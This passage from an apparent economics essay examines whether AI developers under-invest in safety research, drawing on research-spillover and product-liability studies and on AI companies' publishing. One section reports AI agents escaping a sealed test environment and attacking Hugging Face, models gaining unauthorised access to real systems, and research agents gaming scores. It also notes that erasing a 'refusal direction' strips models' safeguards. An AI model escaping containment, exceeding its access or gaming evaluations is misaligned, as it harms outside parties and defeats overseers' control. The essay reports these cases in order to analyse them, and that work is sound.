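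Endres and Friehe find that this pattern most likely does not hold under negligence. Firms' incentives then depend on when the government sets its rules, whether each firm has its own due-care standard, and how long precautions last.

Higher liability doesn't always lead to more research, either. In another paper on pollution control, Endres and Friehe (2011) found that firms may do too much research when compensation falls short of the harm and too little when it exceeds the harm, depending on the type of technical change. This could happen with the detector from the licensing example. A company that pays for little of the harm takes only light precautions, so it gains more from making those cheaper than a planner who wants a thorough search would.

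Safety research also competes with a developer's other projects for money. Trout notes that being first with an innovation can bring a lasting advantage, but if other research is more profitable than safety research, the race to be first may draw money away from safety. A developer won't fund safety research that gives it a cost advantage of $20 per customer if it expects to earn $50 per customer by spending the same money on a more capable model.

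### Lawsuits and accident findings

After an accident, the developer responsible is usually in the best position to find out what went wrong. Its findings could help every other developer avoid the same accident, but they could also help the victims in court.

The available evidence comes mostly from outside AI. Trout mentions critics of insurance who have documented insurers encouraging clients to hide information to avoid liability. For cybersecurity, he cites a 2022 article by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. Legal privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients from use in court. A company that investigates an accident through its lawyers may be able to protect the findings, but risks losing that protection if it shares them.

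Trout and colleagues want governments to clarify liability for AI accidents and make voluntary reporting easier. They propose an anonymous database modelled on NASA's database of aviation incidents. Their proposals suggest that people in the industry see legal exposure as an obstacle to reporting, but don't show how many findings stay private because of it.

Strict liability should cause less of this secrecy than negligence. In a negligence case, a memo showing that engineers knew about a flaw can decide the outcome. Such a memo matters less under strict liability. Trout also argues that no-fault rules leave companies less room to escape payment through legal manoeuvres. But the victim still has to prove that the company's system caused the harm, and a good accident report may provide that proof. Research done before an accident can be risky too. The Future of Life Institute's model bill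 covers foreseeable catastrophes involving derived models, so a study that predicted such a catastrophe could strengthen the case against the company that paid for the study.

Negligence gives a firm a separate reason to keep quiet about its safety research. Endres and Friehe, writing about a monopolistic polluter, point out that a firm which meets the legal standard cares mainly about how an innovation might change that standard. If a developer demonstrates a better safety method, courts may start to require it. Under strict liability, a monopolist considers the same factors as a planner would but weights them differently.

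Lawsuits can also spread knowledge if someone collects the results. Trout and colleagues cite the Closed Claims Project, which used pooled data on medical malpractice claims to improve practice and helped to reduce deaths sharply. A single defendant would have had little reason to do that work.

### Selling safety through a supply chain

A provider that sells access to its AI model can recover part of the value of its safety work through its fees, as in Tsoy's model, even if it is not liable for accidents. In one of Tsoy's examples, competing travel agencies run chatbots on the same provider's model. If a chatbot gives a traveller unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers.

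The provider first decides how much safety training to give its model. Each agency then bargains with the provider over an access fee, adds some safety training of its own, and decides how much to sell. The provider's training helps every agency, while an agency's own training helps only itself. The effective amount of safety training behind an agency's chatbot is

k + n^ρ

where k is the agency's own safety data and n is the provider's, including a baseline for the safety the model starts with. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's general data carries over to the agency's work.

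How far the provider falls short depends on its bargaining power, which determines how much of the gain from its training it can keep. If the agencies pay by subscription and still do some safety training of their own, the provider chooses φ^(1/(1−ρ)) times the amount of data that would be best for the industry, where φ is its share of the bargaining power. When φ and ρ are both one half, it chooses a quarter of the best amount. The agencies would gain by jointly paying it to use more data, but each bargains with it separately.

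This shortfall doesn't necessarily make the chatbots less safe. As long as the agencies do some training of their own, they make up exactly what the provider leaves out, so the loss is the money spent repeating similar work. Competition can push agencies to do more training than is best for the industry's profits. Once the provider's training is good enough that the agencies do none, any further shortfall reduces safety.

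Tsoy finds that if a government moves part of the agencies' existing liability for accidents to the provider, the provider raises its access fee to cover it, and everyone's profits and safety training stay the same. For example, a provider that takes over $10 million of expected damages charges $10 million more.

Liability changes behaviour when it covers harm that neither the developer nor its business customers paid for before. It raises the return on safety training, but it also makes the business less profitable, and a smaller business supports less investment. Safety training increases if it can prevent most of the newly covered harm, and may decrease if much of that harm is unavoidable. Strict liability for developers could therefore increase research into harms that outsiders now bear, but for losses that business customers already bear, it might do little more than raise the price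 of access.

Tsoy assumes that errors fall steadily as developers add safety data, and leaves out spillovers between providers as well as catastrophic risk. In Tsoy's sketch of a market with several providers, competition lowers their fees without changing their investment, but one provider's safety work never improves another's AI model. Tsoy's analysis therefore shows how a provider can recover value from its own customers, but gives no reason to think it can recover value from its rivals.

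### How much of the value a firm can keep

The objection is strongest for research that customers notice or that applies only to one company's model. It is weaker for findings that are more general or that prevent rarer accidents. The ratings below are judgements based on these arguments, not measurements.

| Type of safety research | How the firm can profit | What limits the profit | Value the firm can keep |
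|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing frequent errors that customers notice | Higher prices, more customers | Rivals copy the improvement | Most |
| Mapping the features of its own model | Lower damages | Very little, since rivals have little use for the map | Most |
| Training methods that reduce harm to outsiders | Lower damages, a cost advantage, perhaps licence fees | Staff leave, and licences are hard to enforce | Some |
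| Evaluation methods | More trust from customers and insurers | Explaining a test lets rivals copy it | Some |
| General interpretability findings | Lower damages, if the findings lead to useful tools | Most of the uses are elsewhere, and patents may not apply | Little |
| Preventing rare catastrophes | Lower expected damages, up to what the firm could pay | Customers rarely pay for it, and buyers can't check that it works | Little |
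| Findings about its own accidents | Fewer repeat accidents | Victims may use the findings in court | Little, and sometimes a net loss |

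## Statistical studies of research spillovers and liability

Economists have measured how much of the value of ordinary corporate research reaches other firms, and how innovation changes when liability rises or falls. Nearly all the evidence comes from companies that make physical products. Much of it concerns medical devices, because injuries, lawsuits and patents are common enough in that industry to study statistically.

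### Separating shared knowledge from lost customers

Other firms may learn from a firm's research, but they may also lose customers to the better product it leads to. A study that only compared firms' performance with related firms' research spending would mix the two effects, and might find nothing even where both were large.

Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated what firms gain by learning from other firms' research from what they lose when that research helps competitors. They used data on 705 listed American firms from the early 1980s to 2001 and measured how close firms are in two ways. Firms are close in technology if they patent in the same technical fields, and close in the market if they sell in the same industries. For example, a phone maker and an electric-car maker may both patent batteries without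 competing for customers, so the phone maker can only gain from the car maker's research. A maker of petrol cars may learn nothing from the same research and lose sales because of it.

*Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019) estimates spillovers from research and development (R&D) using data on 1,985 firms up to 2015. For each firm, it adds up every other firm's accumulated R&D spending twice, first giving more weight to firms with similar technology, then to firms that compete in similar markets. A firm's market value relative to its capital was about 3% higher when the technology-weighted total was 10% larger, and just under 1% lower when the market-weighted total was 10% larger.

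A boom could produce the first of those patterns even if no firm learned from another's research, since every firm in a booming field spends more on research and is worth more. Both studies therefore use changes in federal and state tax credits, which make a neighbour's research cheaper for reasons that should have little to do with the firm's own prospects. In the later study, this correction cut the apparent benefit to market value by two-thirds, so booms probably explained part of it. The benefit to productivity, on which the estimate of the social return depends, held up.

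Lucking and colleagues calculate the two returns as follows:

social return = (Y/G) × (a + b)

private return = (Y/G) × (a + c/2)

Y/G is the ratio of a firm's output to its accumulated R&D, and it equals 2.345 for the median firm. A 1% increase in a firm's own R&D raises its output by a (0.015%), and a 1% increase in its technological neighbours' R&D raises the firm's output by b (0.231%). A 1% increase in product rivals' R&D lowers the firm's market value by c (0.086%). The formula halves c because the economists assume that half of the lost value comes from lower output and half from lower prices.

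The social return is 57.7% and the private return is 13.6%. An extra dollar of R&D adds about 58 cents a year to output across the economy, but only about 14 cents to the output of the firm that spent it. In the 2013 study by Bloom and colleagues, the figures were 55.0% and 20.7%, though they claimed only that the social return was at least twice the private one. They also claimed that smaller firms' research benefited others less because these firms tend to work in technical niches. The later study found no lasting trend in either return over thirty years, though spillovers rose temporarily during the dot-com boom.

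About three-quarters of the 13.6% private return comes from business taken from rivals (the c/2 term), and only a quarter comes from the firm's own higher productivity. A firm would not get most of that return from safety research that customers can't see.

The ratio of roughly four to one corresponds to m in the earlier model, where it would justify a subsidy of about three-quarters of research costs. Using that figure for AI safety would be rash, because the calculation treats all firms as equal in size and equally connected. It also measures benefits by firms' sales. Preventing an injury to a bystander doesn't increase anyone's sales, so the calculation could miss much of the benefit of safety research.

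Licence fees do not close the gap. Lucking and colleagues note that if a firm paid its neighbour the full value of what it learned, the neighbour's research would not raise the firm's market value. The rise in market value is therefore a benefit that the firm did not pay for through licence fees.

### Liability and the amount of research

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared large American manufacturers with different liability costs in the 1980s. At the average level of costs, liability raised research intensity by 15%, so a company that would otherwise have spent $100 million on research spent $115 million. The effect was positive at low and moderate costs but negative at very high ones. It was also stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, which makes sense if firms were redesigning products because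 courts had begun to blame the design.

This study's weakness is that it compares different firms rather than the same firm before and after a change. A company with novel and dangerous products may pay a lot for liability insurance and also do a lot of research, without either causing the other.

In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2016), Galasso and Luo studied changes in state laws that cap what patients can win from doctors for pain and suffering. Twenty-five states introduced or removed such caps between 1985 and 2005. When a cap was in force, inventors in the state patented about 14% fewer medical instruments than the state's usual level and the national trend would predict. For the median state, that meant about four fewer patents a year.

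Lower liability reduced innovation, apparently because doctors had been buying safer devices partly to avoid lawsuits. The drop was largest in fields with many malpractice claims, such as surgery and orthopaedics, and small and statistically insignificant in dentistry and optics.

Galasso and Luo found no effect of the caps on patents for non-medical measuring and testing instruments, so a general decline in invention in the states that capped damages is unlikely to explain their result. But the caps protected doctors, not device makers. Malpractice liability is also based on negligence, so the study is evidence about the effect of the size of damages rather than about strict liability.

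They also sorted patents by how often later patents cited them, as a measure of technological value. Caps had no statistically significant effect on the most-cited fifth or the least-cited fifth, and the drop was among the patents in between. Citations are also a rough measure of how much other inventors build on a patent, so liability may do less for the most widely useful inventions, although the researchers did not set out to test this.

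### When suppliers refuse to sell

In one well-documented case, more liability led to much less innovation. Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after widespread problems with its implants. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and had the money to pay. Suppliers of silicone faced many lawsuits over breast implants around the same time.

For a large chemical company, implants were a small market with an alarming legal risk. In a January 1993 letter that Galasso and Luo reprint, DuPont told its customers about the "unpredictable and excessive costs" of doing business with implant makers. Other suppliers withdrew too, which left makers of heart valves and pacemakers short of materials even though nobody had complained about their products.

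*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared patents for implants, excluding jaw and breast implants, with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. DuPont's polymer patenting did not fall, because the company had plenty of other customers.

American firms' implant patenting fell even relative to that of foreign firms, which points to the shortage of materials as a cause. The scandals might have put patients off implants in general or frightened implant makers, but foreign firms would have felt both effects too. The shortage would have affected them less because they could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. In 1998, Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting recovered four to five years later.

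The DuPont case fits the downturn that Viscusi and Moore found at very high liability costs. It also suggests that the total amount of liability matters less than who bears it. DuPont faced claims far larger than its earnings from implants, and refusing to sell was cheaper than making the implants safer.

### Liability and the direction of research

Unlike these patent counts, *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) separates safety inventions from others. In October 2009, a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that a scanner with the wrong settings had exposed 206 patients to up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during brain scans. *The New York Times* ran more than 20 articles on medical radiation over the next two years.

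The study compared eight classes of patents for limiting or monitoring radiation with 132 classes covering other features of the same kinds of machine. After 2010, patenting in the safety classes was about 110% higher than the earlier pattern would predict. Some of that difference may have come from firms moving engineers from other features to safety, which would have reduced patenting in the comparison classes. With comparison groups less exposed to this problem, such as medical implants, the increase was between 36% and 87%. The sample was also small, with only 234 patents in the eight safety classes.

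Patients and hospitals became more worried about radiation, and hospitals became more willing to replace their scanners, but liability rules did not change. The study is therefore good evidence that safety research responds to incentives, but only indirect evidence about liability. The whole industry responded, including companies whose scanners had played no part in the accidents. Some improvements were simple alerts, which spread through standards set by the manufacturers' trade association. Others relied on a method of reconstructing images that the industry had known about for years but had not used because it was slower and gave worse pictures.

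Lawsuits themselves also seem to push firms towards safety, although they delay new products. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading medical-device firms from 1995 to 2020. Sixteen of them faced a total of 37 mass lawsuits, covering 215,483 individual cases. During a lawsuit, which usually lasted about seven years, the defendant was about 40% less likely to apply to launch a new product in the same category. Applications fell less among other firms in that category and did not fall in other categories. The firms kept patenting at the same rate, and the devices they introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than their earlier ones.

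Lawsuits are not random, and a firm with a defective product might have launched fewer new products even without being sued. Galasso and Luo therefore used two outside factors that changed the chance of a lawsuit. One was a 2008 Supreme Court ruling that shielded devices that had passed the strictest federal review. The other was an unpublished database of injury and malfunction reports that the US Food and Drug Administration collected for 100 product categories from 1999 to 2019. The decline in new products appeared in both tests.

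The hidden database also adds to the earlier evidence on accident findings, because how much the public could learn about a device's failures significantly affected the chance of a lawsuit. A company that shares bad news therefore probably does raise its risk of being sued. Fixing a product can also be risky, because a plaintiff's lawyers may treat the new design as proof that the old one was defective, so lawyers advise firms to think carefully before redesigning a product during a lawsuit.

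### What the two sets of studies leave unmeasured

These studies support both halves of the argument about strict liability, that liability can move firms towards safer technology and that firms collect only a fraction of the value of their research. The American firms in the spillover studies already faced product liability, yet their private returns were still far below the social returns. The studies don't show how large this gap was for safety research in particular.

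None of these studies measures what share of the safety research prompted by liability is useful to other firms. Multiplying Viscusi and Moore's 15% increase by the four-to-one ratio would be wrong, because the ratio is an average over all kinds of research. Research done to avoid lawsuits may spill over less than average if firms mostly fix faults peculiar to their own products. The lack of a response among the most-cited patents is weak evidence for this. Such research may also spill over more than average, as the scanner alerts did once the trade association had turned them into standards.

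A researcher could trace which other manufacturers used the ideas in the safety patents that followed the scanner accidents, and estimate how much those ideas reduced radiation doses for patients scanned on their machines. A similar study after a change in liability law would come close to measuring the spillovers from safety research that liability prompts.

### Applying the estimates to AI developers

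The four-to-one ratio is an average over firms in many industries, most of them manufacturers. The few companies that develop the most advanced AI are close in both senses that Bloom and colleagues distinguish, because they train similar models and sell them to many of the same customers. A safety finding from one is therefore unusually useful to the others, but the company that made it also has an unusually strong incentive to withhold it. In the 2013 study, rivalry was strongest in pharmaceuticals, probably because drug companies compete with near-copies of each other's products, and AI may well be similar.

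This closeness would also make the method fail, because the method needs some firms that share a technology but not a market, or the reverse. Lucking and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.43 between the two pools of research, which left enough such firms to compare. A group of five AI developers might not include any such firms.

Fast copying should widen the gap. A scanner company that learns of a rival's invention still has to redesign a machine and get it approved by a regulator, whereas an AI developer might use a published training method in its next training run. Staff moves between companies should also widen the gap. Galasso and Luo cite Marx and colleagues (2009), who found that rules on non-compete clauses affect how inventors move and knowledge spreads, and Lucking and colleagues add that people learn more from those who work nearby. Both findings suggest large spillovers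 among developers in California, though leaks may also push them towards secrecy.

Another problem is that these studies use patents to measure innovation and to decide which firms work on similar technology. An alignment method that a developer publishes as a paper or keeps as a trade secret would appear in neither measure. A researcher who counted AI safety patents after a new liability law might find no change even if the law had doubled the amount of safety research.

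Scanner makers also had a safer method available when the accidents happened. In Galasso and Luo's model, fear of accidents raises innovation overall when products are much less safe than existing science allows, and may lower it when they are already near that limit. Some AI failures look like the first case, since a developer could probably prevent many unapproved payments with existing tools. Preventing a much more capable system from pursuing its own goals may require science that nobody has done yet. Liability would then raise the reward for that science without making it easier, and the medical evidence is little guide to how developers would respond.

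The last difference is that there is little history of AI damages. Viscusi and Moore could compare manufacturers by their liability costs because insurers used past claims to set prices. There is no comparable record for AI catastrophes, so it is unclear whether a strict liability law would put developers in the range where liability raised research or the range where it lowered it. Galasso and Luo expect suppliers to withdraw when harms are hard to predict and the firms they supply are small enough to go bankrupt, and they name AI as a field where this could happen.

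The Future of Life Institute's bill could create that situation for companies that release their models' weights, since they would be liable for derived models while perhaps earning little from the release. Like DuPont, such a company might stop supplying the weights. That could prevent some dangerous uses, but it would also deprive outside researchers of weights they need to study how models work.

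## What AI developers research, publish and share

If the argument about strict liability is right, we would expect AI developers to fund safety research that cuts their own losses and neglect research that mostly helps others. None of them has yet worked under strict liability for catastrophes, so their conduct can't test the rule itself. But they already face lawsuits, nervous customers and the threat of regulation, which should give them similar incentives.

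The industry's best-known safety method spread between companies through papers that anyone could read for free, which at first seems to contradict the prediction that developers will underfund safety research others can use.

### How learning from human preferences spread

Reinforcement learning from human feedback took its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), a paper by Paul Christiano and five co-authors at OpenAI and DeepMind. They had people watch pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or a video game and pick the better one. A second model learned to predict those choices, and its predictions became the reward for the system in training. This let people teach a goal that they could recognise but not write as a formula, such as a backflip.

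OpenAI was then a non-profit funded by donations, and Google owned DeepMind. Neither sold a chatbot, so neither could expect the method to win customers or prevent lawsuits soon. OpenAI made language models trained this way the default for its paying customers in January 2022, four and a half years later.

Rivals adopted the method quickly once it had a commercial use. Anthropic published its own version within three months. In December 2022 it published Constitutional AI, in which an AI model takes over many of the human judgments. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles, then uses the same principles to choose between pairs of answers. Meta used human feedback for Llama 2-Chat in 2023. It got the idea for free but had to pay for the data, collecting more than 1.4 million human comparisons, according to *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate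 Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026).

In December 2024, OpenAI published deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the text of the company's safety rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. Like Anthropic's Constitutional AI, it relies on written rules and AI-generated training data. Trout treats both as descendants of the 2017 method. Because both companies started from the same earlier work, it is harder to say how much OpenAI took from Anthropic in the two years between the two publications.

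This history shows that developers don't keep all their safety knowledge to themselves. It is weaker evidence that they will pay for research of general use. A non-profit and a corporate laboratory with no chatbot to sell took the first and riskiest step, and the later steps made products that people wanted to buy. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, credit applied alignment research with helping to make Anthropic's and OpenAI's products prominent. Secrecy would have been difficult anyway, because three of the 2017 paper's six authors later worked at Anthropic.

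### Interpretability tools that anyone can use

Customers have less reason to pay for interpretability. Trout dates the start of serious work on the mechanisms inside neural networks to *Circuits*, a project that Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020. Later researchers developed tools such as the sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into many features that people can try to label.

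In 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its openly available Gemma 2 models. Producing it took over a fifth of the computing power OpenAI used to train GPT-3, far more than most universities could afford. Google DeepMind released a second version for the Gemma 3 models in December 2025.

Google was generous to release free tools for studying Gemma, but the release does little to weaken its competitive position, since rivals have little use for a map of Gemma's features. A rival can copy the technique, but then it has to pay for the computing power itself. Google can also use the research that outsiders do on Gemma with these tools.

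Other interpretability findings carry over from one model to another. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues, working through a philanthropically funded training programme, found that refusals in many open chat models depend on a single direction in the model's internal activity. Erasing that direction makes a model stop refusing harmful requests. The AI agents in the 2026 study by Chen and colleagues edited the same direction to make models harder to trick. But anyone who has a model's weights can also use the finding to remove its safeguards, so a subsidy that counted only the benefits of spillovers would overpay for findings like this one.

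Anthropic is using interpretability to examine what its models believed during a series of security incidents in 2026. People disagree about whether such tools will be good enough to prevent accidents. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on safety, Anthropic's chief executive wants tools by 2027 that can "reliably detect most model problems", but some of the index's reviewers object that "detection is not prevention".

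### Counting safety research

Strauss and colleagues sorted 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. Safety and reliability accounted for 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the universities.

The researchers also searched titles and abstracts for particular risks of AI products in use. The table credits each institution only for its share of a paper's authors.

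| Subject | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including hallucinations and coding errors | 24 | 28 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 |
| Audits, model documentation and standards | 7 | 15 |
| Persuasion, flattery and reward hacking | 6 | 16 |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 |
| All generative AI research | 1,527 | 3,578 |

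These figures look like the reverse of the prediction, because the companies published a lot about aligning and testing models in general and almost nothing about copyright, over which they face nearly 30 lawsuits. But a company that studies its own legal exposure has little reason to publish the results, so published papers are a poor place to look for research that protects the firm. Strauss and colleagues note that records of how people use a product can reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation, and they call companies' secrecy about such records "an economically rational response to litigation risk and competitive pressure".

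The figures for accuracy do fit the prediction. Universities published more than twice as many papers as the companies overall, but the companies nearly matched them on accuracy, where customers notice failures such as invented facts and broken code. On misinformation, which mostly harms people other than the customer, universities published almost seven times as many papers as the companies. The counts are small and come from keyword searches, so only the large differences mean much.

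Strauss and colleagues also found signs that published AI research fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may be holding back papers for competitive reasons. A count of papers doesn't show whether a company has stopped doing research or only stopped publishing it. Safety has become a much larger part of the main machine-learning conferences in recent years, so a count that ends in March 2025 is already dated.

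Another count gives a different ranking. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a research project at Georgetown University, credits Microsoft with 326 articles on AI safety from 2019 to 2024, IBM with 241 and Amazon with 194. OpenAI and Anthropic don't make the top ten. They publish much of their work on their own websites, and Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, one of the main research databases. The Observatory also credits a company with a whole article if one of its employees is an author.

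Counting people avoids some of these problems. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety research, up from about 300 in 2022. In the opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) describes the companies' investment in safety staff as a rounding error beside their spending on more powerful systems. But headcounts leave out the researchers' computing power, which for some projects costs more than their salaries.

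In July 2026, seven reviewers for the AI Safety Index graded nine companies on "existential safety", which includes technical research and support for outside researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six an F. The index found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. The grades also cover strategy and internal monitoring, and the organisation behind the index campaigns for tighter rules.

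None of these measures shows what share of a developer's safety budget goes to findings others can use. Calculating that share would require the developer's internal accounts, with each project sorted by who benefits.

Surveys can't show that safety research is underfunded in the economic sense either. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, 70% said that society should give safety research more priority. But respondents who want slightly more research and respondents who want ten times as much give the same answer. Respondents also weren't asked who should pay, or what other research society should give up. In the 2016 version of the survey, only 49% said safety should get more priority. Safety research grew between the two surveys, so the amount researchers think is needed must have grown faster. They may well be right, but whether there is an economic shortfall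 depends on costs and benefits that the survey didn't measure.

### The security incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a sealed test environment through an unknown software flaw and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside company's test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake.

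Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company, to protect itself, paused some tests, moved risky ones to stronger isolation and built a monitor that stops a model when it tries to break out.

The largest shift of staff came earlier, in a company-wide effort to strengthen defences that Anthropic began in early April. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Anthropic's stated reason was that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because its new model had become a target for well-resourced attackers. Most teams had finished by early summer, although ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented the engineers' move as part of the response to the July incidents.

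For comparison, 150 people is a quarter of the estimated 600 who did technical safety research worldwide in 2025. Most of the 150 engineers spent a few months hardening systems rather than doing research. Still, the move shows how quickly and on what scale a developer can act when it is itself at risk. The work also gave outsiders some protection, since a model that can't get out of Anthropic's systems can't attack anyone else's.

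As part of its response, Anthropic also published rules for organisations that test its models without the usual safeguards. Testers should, for example, confirm that a task has a solution, because a model facing an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around the limits. Any developer can use that advice, but Anthropic also had a private reason to give it, because the July incidents had happened in another organisation's test environment.

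The most general finding came from an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model on 80 of its own training tasks where models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. Neither the model before this training nor Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. The result gives every developer a reason to check its training tasks for loopholes, although each would have to build its own system to do that.

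OpenAI also helped its rivals. ITPro reports that it published an account of its incident and an independent review by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, published a report too. Within weeks, Anthropic had used the details OpenAI shared to design some of its simulations, without paying OpenAI.

Companies have legal reasons to keep accident findings private, so this openness is surprising. Anthropic later admitted that its audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious, an admission that a victim's lawyer could quote in court. But outsiders already knew about some of the events. Hugging Face had been attacked, and the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident involving an Anthropic model. A company gains less from silence when somebody else can disclose what happened.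 Accidents that no outsider noticed would be a better test of openness, but there is no public record of how many such accidents developers keep private.

### When AI agents do the research

Safety research may soon cost much less. Chen and colleagues had AI agents try to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get past a model's safeguards by trickery. For each problem, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them for up to 48 hours. Each attempt had about half an hour of training on one specialised chip. The agents could see their scores on three to five public tests, but not the questions, and the researchers kept a further test hidden. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities or copied the behaviour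 of a stronger model.

The agents found methods that worked for all ten problems. According to Anthropic, these methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. The best methods also improved results on the hidden test and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The researchers then compared the agents with 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven problems. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. At about $4 an hour per agent, the AI model fees came to roughly $130, plus the cost of the chips. The researchers paid the humans $150 an hour.

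This comparison favors the agents. They could learn from each result and try again, whereas the humans submitted an idea and never saw how it performed. The agents' figure for each problem is also the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, and say that researchers at leading companies might have done better. Agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method to get a higher score by chance.

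The study also gives rare evidence of spillovers in safety research. The small models came from Alibaba, Microsoft, Meta, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, so researchers working with Anthropic found ways to make its competitors' models safer. The agents also depended heavily on published work, and 98% of their methods for the flattery problem built on one technique from a 2023 paper. Without their literature survey, the agents closed 21% of the gap on that problem, down from 29%. When they couldn't read one another's results, the share fell from 23% to 17%. Each comparison rests on a single run, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain, but their direction fits Arrow's account of research as an input to further research.

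Lower research costs would remove some of the shortfall under strict liability but also create new shortfalls. Suppose automation halves the cost of every project like the one in the opening case, which saved the discoverer $20 million and the whole industry $100 million. The original project now costs $15 million instead of $30 million, so the discoverer goes ahead without a subsidy. A $90 million project now costs $45 million, which is still more than the discoverer would save, so it doesn't happen. A project that used to cost $150 million, more than the whole industry would save, now costs $75 million. It has become worth doing for the industry but not for the discoverer.

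As the labour gets cheaper, other inputs limit the research. The agents needed public tests to aim at, which somebody has to design. Chen and colleagues point out that new or very rare failures may have no tests at all. Some failures may also appear only when a model works for days, which makes each attempt slow and expensive.

Access to models may matter most. In a further experiment, a weaker Claude model worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Its best method closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version. Outsiders could not have run this experiment without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic has published the software that runs the agents, but outsiders can use it only on models they can train. If fear of liability led companies to stop releasing weights, cheap automated researchers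 would have fewer models to work on.

### Why companies publish without being paid

The agents' software was one of several tools recently released for free. In March 2026, Zhang, Sleight and Benton released another free agent, which corrects safety failures with little human help (*A3*, 2026). Chen and colleagues tested their methods with Petri, a free tool for auditing a model's behaviour. Developers also exchange some knowledge through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Companies must therefore gain something from safety research besides lower damages.

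Recruitment is probably the most dependable of the other gains. Strauss and colleagues observe that academic experts constantly move between universities and company laboratories, and an academic career depends on publications. A company that forbids its researchers to publish has to pay them more or lose them. Both agent studies had lead authors from the Anthropic Fellows Program, which gives outside researchers a chance to work on safety with the company.

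Publishing also helps a company's reputation, because customers and officials who can't judge a model's safety may judge the company's papers instead. This favours striking results. A report that an approach failed could save each rival the cost of trying it but would do little for the reputation of the company that wrote it.

Staff conviction comes closest to supplying the motive that strict liability leaves out. Many people at these companies believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and Strauss and colleagues think this belief has shaped corporate research and led it to neglect harms that are already happening. That would explain why companies study dangers that no customer has yet complained about. But companies also face commercial pressure. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause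 development on their own when risks become too high, and some cited their competitors.

A company may also publish to influence regulation. If lawmakers adopted Anthropic's rules for testers, for example, Anthropic would already comply while its rivals would have to catch up. This motive gives developers a reason to publish test procedures and safety policies, but much less reason to publish basic science. OpenAI's $7.5 million contribution to a British government fund for independent alignment research is harder to explain this way, though it may have earned some goodwill.

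These motives could change a decision. If publishing the training method in the opening case were worth $10 million in recruitment and reputation, the discoverer's $30 million project would break even. A $90 million project would still lose money. The motives also vary greatly between companies. A company without them can still use what others publish, and so can developers that received an F for existential safety.

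## Pooled research and shared liability

In the five-firm example, each firm spends $33.3 million on research when it decides alone, although all five would be better off if each spent $300 million. They could reach that level by choosing their research together, because they would then count the savings to every member. If the firms pay in full for their accidents, the joint choice is also the planner's choice, and it needs no public money.

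This is harder than the example suggests, because the example's firms don't compete for customers and all of them join the agreement.

### When cooperation increases research

The standard model of joint research between competitors is Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin's *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1988). Two firms choose how much research to do to lower their production costs, and then how much to produce. In suitable units, a firm's output rises by two for every dollar that its own unit cost falls, and drops by one for every dollar that its rival's falls. If firm 1's research cuts its own unit cost by $1, it also cuts the rival's by σ dollars, so the rival's output changes by

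2σ − 1

The rival gains when σ is 0.7, because the help it receives outweighs the tougher competition, and loses when σ is 0.3. Firms that choose their research jointly take this effect into account, so they do more research than firms that choose separately if σ is above one half, and less if it is below.

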